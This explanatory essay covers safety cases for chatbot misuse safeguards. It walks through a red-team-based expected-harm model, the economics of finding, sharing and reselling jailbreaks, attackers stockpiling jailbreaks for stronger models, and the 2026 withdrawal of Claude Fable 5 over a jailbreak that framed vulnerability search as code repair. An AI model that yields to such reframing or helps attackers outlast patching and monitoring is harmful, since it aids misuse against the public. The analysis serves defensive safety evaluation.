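Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot will never help with a weapon, but companies still have to decide whether to release their chatbots. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each of them directly, and it includes an argument for why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. For example, the claim that a chatbot adds little to the risk of a chemical attack could rest on three others: text answers are the only way the chatbot could help, its safeguards make those answers too hard to get, and the company will keep the safeguards switched on. The broad claim needs all three. If each is 90% likely, independently of the others, the chance that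 all three are true is only 73%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't seriously help someone cause harm even if it tried, citing its failure on tests of dangerous skills. Once a model passes those tests, the developer has to base the case on safeguards instead, and then the cost of finding a jailbreak matters.

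### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind of case for a hypothetical assistant. Their broad claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, T. They consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and assume that only one route to large-scale harm matters. The case then proceeds in five steps:

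| Step | What the developer does | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the requests | Experts write the harmful requests that a novice would need answered | The set represents what real attackers would ask |
| 2. Attack the safeguards | A red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get answers, and the developer records the hours spent | Testers are on average more skilled than a novice, and as well funded and motivated |
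| 3. Add the cost of bans | A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a closed account | Experts can allow for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| 4. Convert hours into harm | A formula combines the delay with estimates of how long novices persist | The time an attempt takes is the only thing the assistant changes |
| 5. Keep testing after release | The red team continues, and the developer corrects any dangerous rise in risk within a month | Harm builds up slowly enough for a month to be sufficient |

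Much of the effort in the second step goes into motivating the testers. Contractors earn bonuses for successful attacks and own no shares in the developer. The developer drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers can also buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

The fourth step uses the formula

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with no assistant and with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

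To get p(t) for the guarded assistant, the developer shifts the curve for an unguarded one:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, as estimated from the red team's results. The novice makes the same progress as with the unguarded assistant, but takes E(r) longer.

Suppose a novice works eight hours a day and makes four requests, and each takes two extra hours to get past the safeguards. Every day of progress then takes two days. In this invented example, the chance of success with an unguarded assistant is 0.2% after 15 days, and the guarded column gives the chance that the unguarded assistant would provide in half the time:

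| Time the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 6 | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 2 | 0.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | – | 0.016 | 0.56 | 0.164 |

If each success causes $100 million in damage, the guarded assistant adds $14.8 million of expected harm per year, while the unguarded one would add $54.4 million. If T is $20 million, the developer could release the guarded version.

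The result depends heavily on the inputs. The formula assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a helpful assistant might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled to 40, the added harm would rise to about $31 million, well above the threshold. The formula also assumes that novices send the guarded assistant every request they would send an unguarded one. When jailbreaking takes more time than the answers save, the formula can make the assistant appear to reduce risk, although a sensible novice would stop using it. A developer could correct this by never letting a novice's estimated chance of success with the guarded assistant fall below the chance with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them.

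The asymmetry between attack and defense affects E(r), because the red team has to estimate how long evasion takes without knowing which attacks it has missed. If anyone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, E(r) drops to nearly zero for all 20 novices, and the added harm returns to $54.4 million. Comparing the average tester with the average novice doesn't cover this case, because novices can use the best jailbreak anyone posts, including one from a hobbyist who intends no harm. This is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching for jailbreaks, and buying them, after the release.

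Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had a long project to complete. A developer who corrected the problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access, would be in time. They assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't prompt more people to try. The simulation also doesn't help with attacks that take only a few days or a few requests, a problem they leave open.

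### When an attack is worth its price

The novice in this safety case gives up after a certain amount of time. An attacker who wants money will instead compare costs with returns. An attack is worthwhile if

qV > S + c

where V is the value of a success, q is the chance that the jailbroken model's help leads to one, S is the cost of finding the jailbreak and c is every other cost.

Suppose V is $50,000, q is 20% and c is $2,000. The expected value is $10,000, so after subtracting c the attacker can afford to spend up to $8,000 on the search. Timm and colleagues gave $14,200 as a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search. If that figure is right, it would deter this attacker from searching alone. If n such attackers split the cost S equally, each pays S/n, so two would pay $7,100 each and expect a profit, and a thousand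 would pay $14.20 each.

A seller can arrange the sharing. If b people a day buy the jailbreak at price w, and it works for L days before the company blocks it, searching is profitable when

b · w · L > S

Halving the time to a patch therefore deters the seller as much as doubling the search cost. With ten buyers a day at $100 each, the seller's position is as follows:

| Days until the patch | Buyers | Search cost per buyer | Seller's profit or loss |
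|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1,420 | –$13,200 |
| 14 | 140 | $101 | –$200 |
| 30 | 300 | $47 | $15,800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $14.20 | $85,800 |

Sharing a jailbreak widely also makes the company more likely to discover it. If each buyer has a 1% chance of alerting the company, the jailbreak will reach about 100 buyers on average before the company patches it, at a search cost of $142 per buyer. A small group that keeps its jailbreak private pays more per person but may be able to use it for much longer.

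The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe would also buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford on the black market. This would get some of them patched, but it would also add a wealthy buyer to the market, which could encourage more people to search for jailbreaks. A dishonest seller could also sell the same jailbreak to an attacker first.

Someone who wants to cause mass harm may value success more than any amount of money, in which case the price stops them only if it exceeds their budget. Even $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice, so for better-funded novices, the safeguards would have to rely on time, skill and the risk of getting caught. If another company's model would work just as well, S is the price of breaking that model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts that price at under $300 for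 both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Three claims a developer might make

A developer could make any of three claims about jailbreaks:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack exists | A proof covering every permitted input, with a formal definition of harm | One jailbreak |
| Attacks cost more than a named attacker can spend | A stated attacker and budget, a search by people at least as capable, and an allowance for sharing and resale | A jailbreak that this attacker can find or buy within the budget |
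| The company catches and fixes successful attacks before serious harm | Measured detection rates and repair times, and an estimate of how quickly harm could follow | An attack that goes unnoticed, or does its damage before the repair |

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best in FAR.AI's test, do not claim that their models can resist every jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for any company. OpenAI concedes, in a launch post that Kahn quotes, that people will find new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

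Anthropic comes close to making the second claim. Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to keep any other jailbreaks narrow. As evidence, it cites thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations, none of whom found a universal jailbreak before launch. But the statement doesn't specify an attacker or a price, so a reader can't tell who would find such a jailbreak too expensive. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical case is more precise because it specifies the novice's budget.

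Both companies also rely on the third claim. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and OpenAI describes a process of "rapid remediation". These are sensible measures, but a safety case would also need their results, such as the share of successful attacks that monitoring catches and how long a fix usually takes. Anthropic's statement gives neither figure. According to Kahn, OpenAI didn't specify how it had dealt with the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

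Outsiders who find a jailbreak can't be sure the company will fix it. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to researchers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete reporting routes. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so a researcher without those contacts would probably find it even harder to get a company to act.

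The companies' published safety frameworks mostly cover when a model needs strong safeguards, not how much an attack must cost before those safeguards are strong enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the frameworks identify serious risks, set capability thresholds and require further safeguards when a model crosses one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a number for T, a developer can estimate the harm that an assistant adds but has nothing to compare that estimate with.

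Some reports already have the structure of a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, two of which have subclaims. It grades the claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which are hard to compare with a threshold.

Anthropic also claimed in its June statement that the safeguards bring Fable 5's risks down to about the level of models already on the market. A developer can test this claim more easily than an absolute limit on harm, but it is reassuring only if the existing models are safe enough. If every company compares its models with the others', each release can look acceptable while the total risk rises.

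### Attackers who wait

The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) argues that the small number of serious attacks could be misleading if companies cite it as evidence that their safeguards work. Someone with a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model, because using it now would risk revealing it to the company.

The essay assumes that the chance a saved jailbreak still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by one unit every τ months, the time in which model capability doubles. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

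U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on estimates by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For several values of h, the formulas give:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
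|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | – | – |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Waiting is worthwhile only if an unused jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. Some jailbreaks last from one model to the next. FAR.AI found that a public one still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the model's developer had apparently left a known weakness open. OpenAI and Anthropic patch more actively, and nobody outside those companies knows how long an unused jailbreak keeps working on their models.

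The case for waiting is also weaker in some respects than the model suggests. In the model, an attacker uses a jailbreak once, but a careful attacker might use it quietly for months and still have it when the next AI model arrives. A criminal may also prefer money now, and with a six-month half-life, the 1.2-fold advantage of waiting is too small to outweigh much impatience. The essay describes stockpiling by some well-funded groups as reasonably likely but documents no cases.

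Seeing no serious attack is weaker evidence that safeguards are strong if attackers may be holding back. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that observers would have an 80% chance of seeing a serious attack if the safeguards were weak and a 10% chance if they were strong. Seeing none would raise the probability that the safeguards are strong from 50% to about 82%. If attackers held back often enough to reduce the 80% chance to 30%, seeing none would raise that probability to only about 56%.

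This problem affects results from paid testers less, because testers earn money by revealing what they find. But a bounty has to exceed the value of waiting, which with a half-life of 12 months is nearly twice what the jailbreak is worth to an attacker today. Stockpiling also undermines Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a sudden failure. They assumed that attempts would continue at the usual rate, but groups that had been waiting for a better model might all act when it appeared.

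### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single disputed jailbreak led to the shutdown of two models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It offered Mythos 5, the underlying model, only to trusted organizations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't separate these users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone.

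Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. It said that the technique presented the search for vulnerabilities as ordinary code repair, that the demonstration found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government's letter did not specify its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's description.

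The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was treated differently. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group of partners, but the public launch went ahead on July 9. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and Kahn reported that these seemed similar to the one found in Fable. The cases differ in that the Institute had privileged access and OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks before the launch. Still, it is hard to find a consistent rule about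 jailbreaks that would justify withdrawing one model over a narrow weakness and allowing the other.

### A scale for severity

A shared scale could make such decisions more consistent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed an industry framework when it announced Fable's return. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with the rating system mentioned earlier. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

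An early draft that Anthropic published in the summer shows how a scale like this can work. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers find or obtain it?

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in very common software, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it stays at CJS-0 however easy it is to use.

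Because the first question depends on existing tools, the same jailbreak can change level over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would rate zero.

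This fits the attacker's decision, which depends on what the jailbreak adds. But it also means one company's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak for another company's model. If Anthropic's account is correct, the June jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The government and Anthropic could still have disagreed about what other models can do, so a scale does little to settle such disputes unless an independent party does the scoring.

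### Judging a model by one jailbreak

A single jailbreak disproves the claim that none exists, and anyone can rerun it without relying on the company's own assessment. It may also show how hard it was to find. If outsiders succeed within days after a company has spent thousands of hours testing, the company has probably overestimated how hard its system is to attack. A jailbreak can also spread to thousands of users, and for the worst weapons, even one user succeeding would be unacceptable.

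The main objection is that every current model would fail. Anthropic argues that the standard applied to Fable would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A test that nothing passes also can't distinguish a model that costs $58 to break from one that has withstood months of expert attack. Such a test could discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks or admitting to them. Withdrawing one model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from another, while people who use the withdrawn model to repair software lose it immediately.

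The skill of the person who found the jailbreak also matters. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, observed how quickly somebody had bypassed Fable's restrictions, and a reader replied that this had apparently taken a well-known jailbreaker's entire set of tricks and years of experience. A novice working alone lacks that experience, but no longer needs it once the jailbreaker publishes a version that others can copy.

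The case for withdrawing a model is strongest when a jailbreak works on many dangerous tasks, attackers can get it cheaply, and it could cause harm before the developer can fix it. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the developer responds to a new jailbreak by recalculating E(r) and the expected harm, and restricts access as a last resort if the result exceeds T. Anthropic says the June jailbreak was narrow and added nothing to what other models offered. If so, it would hardly have changed the calculation.
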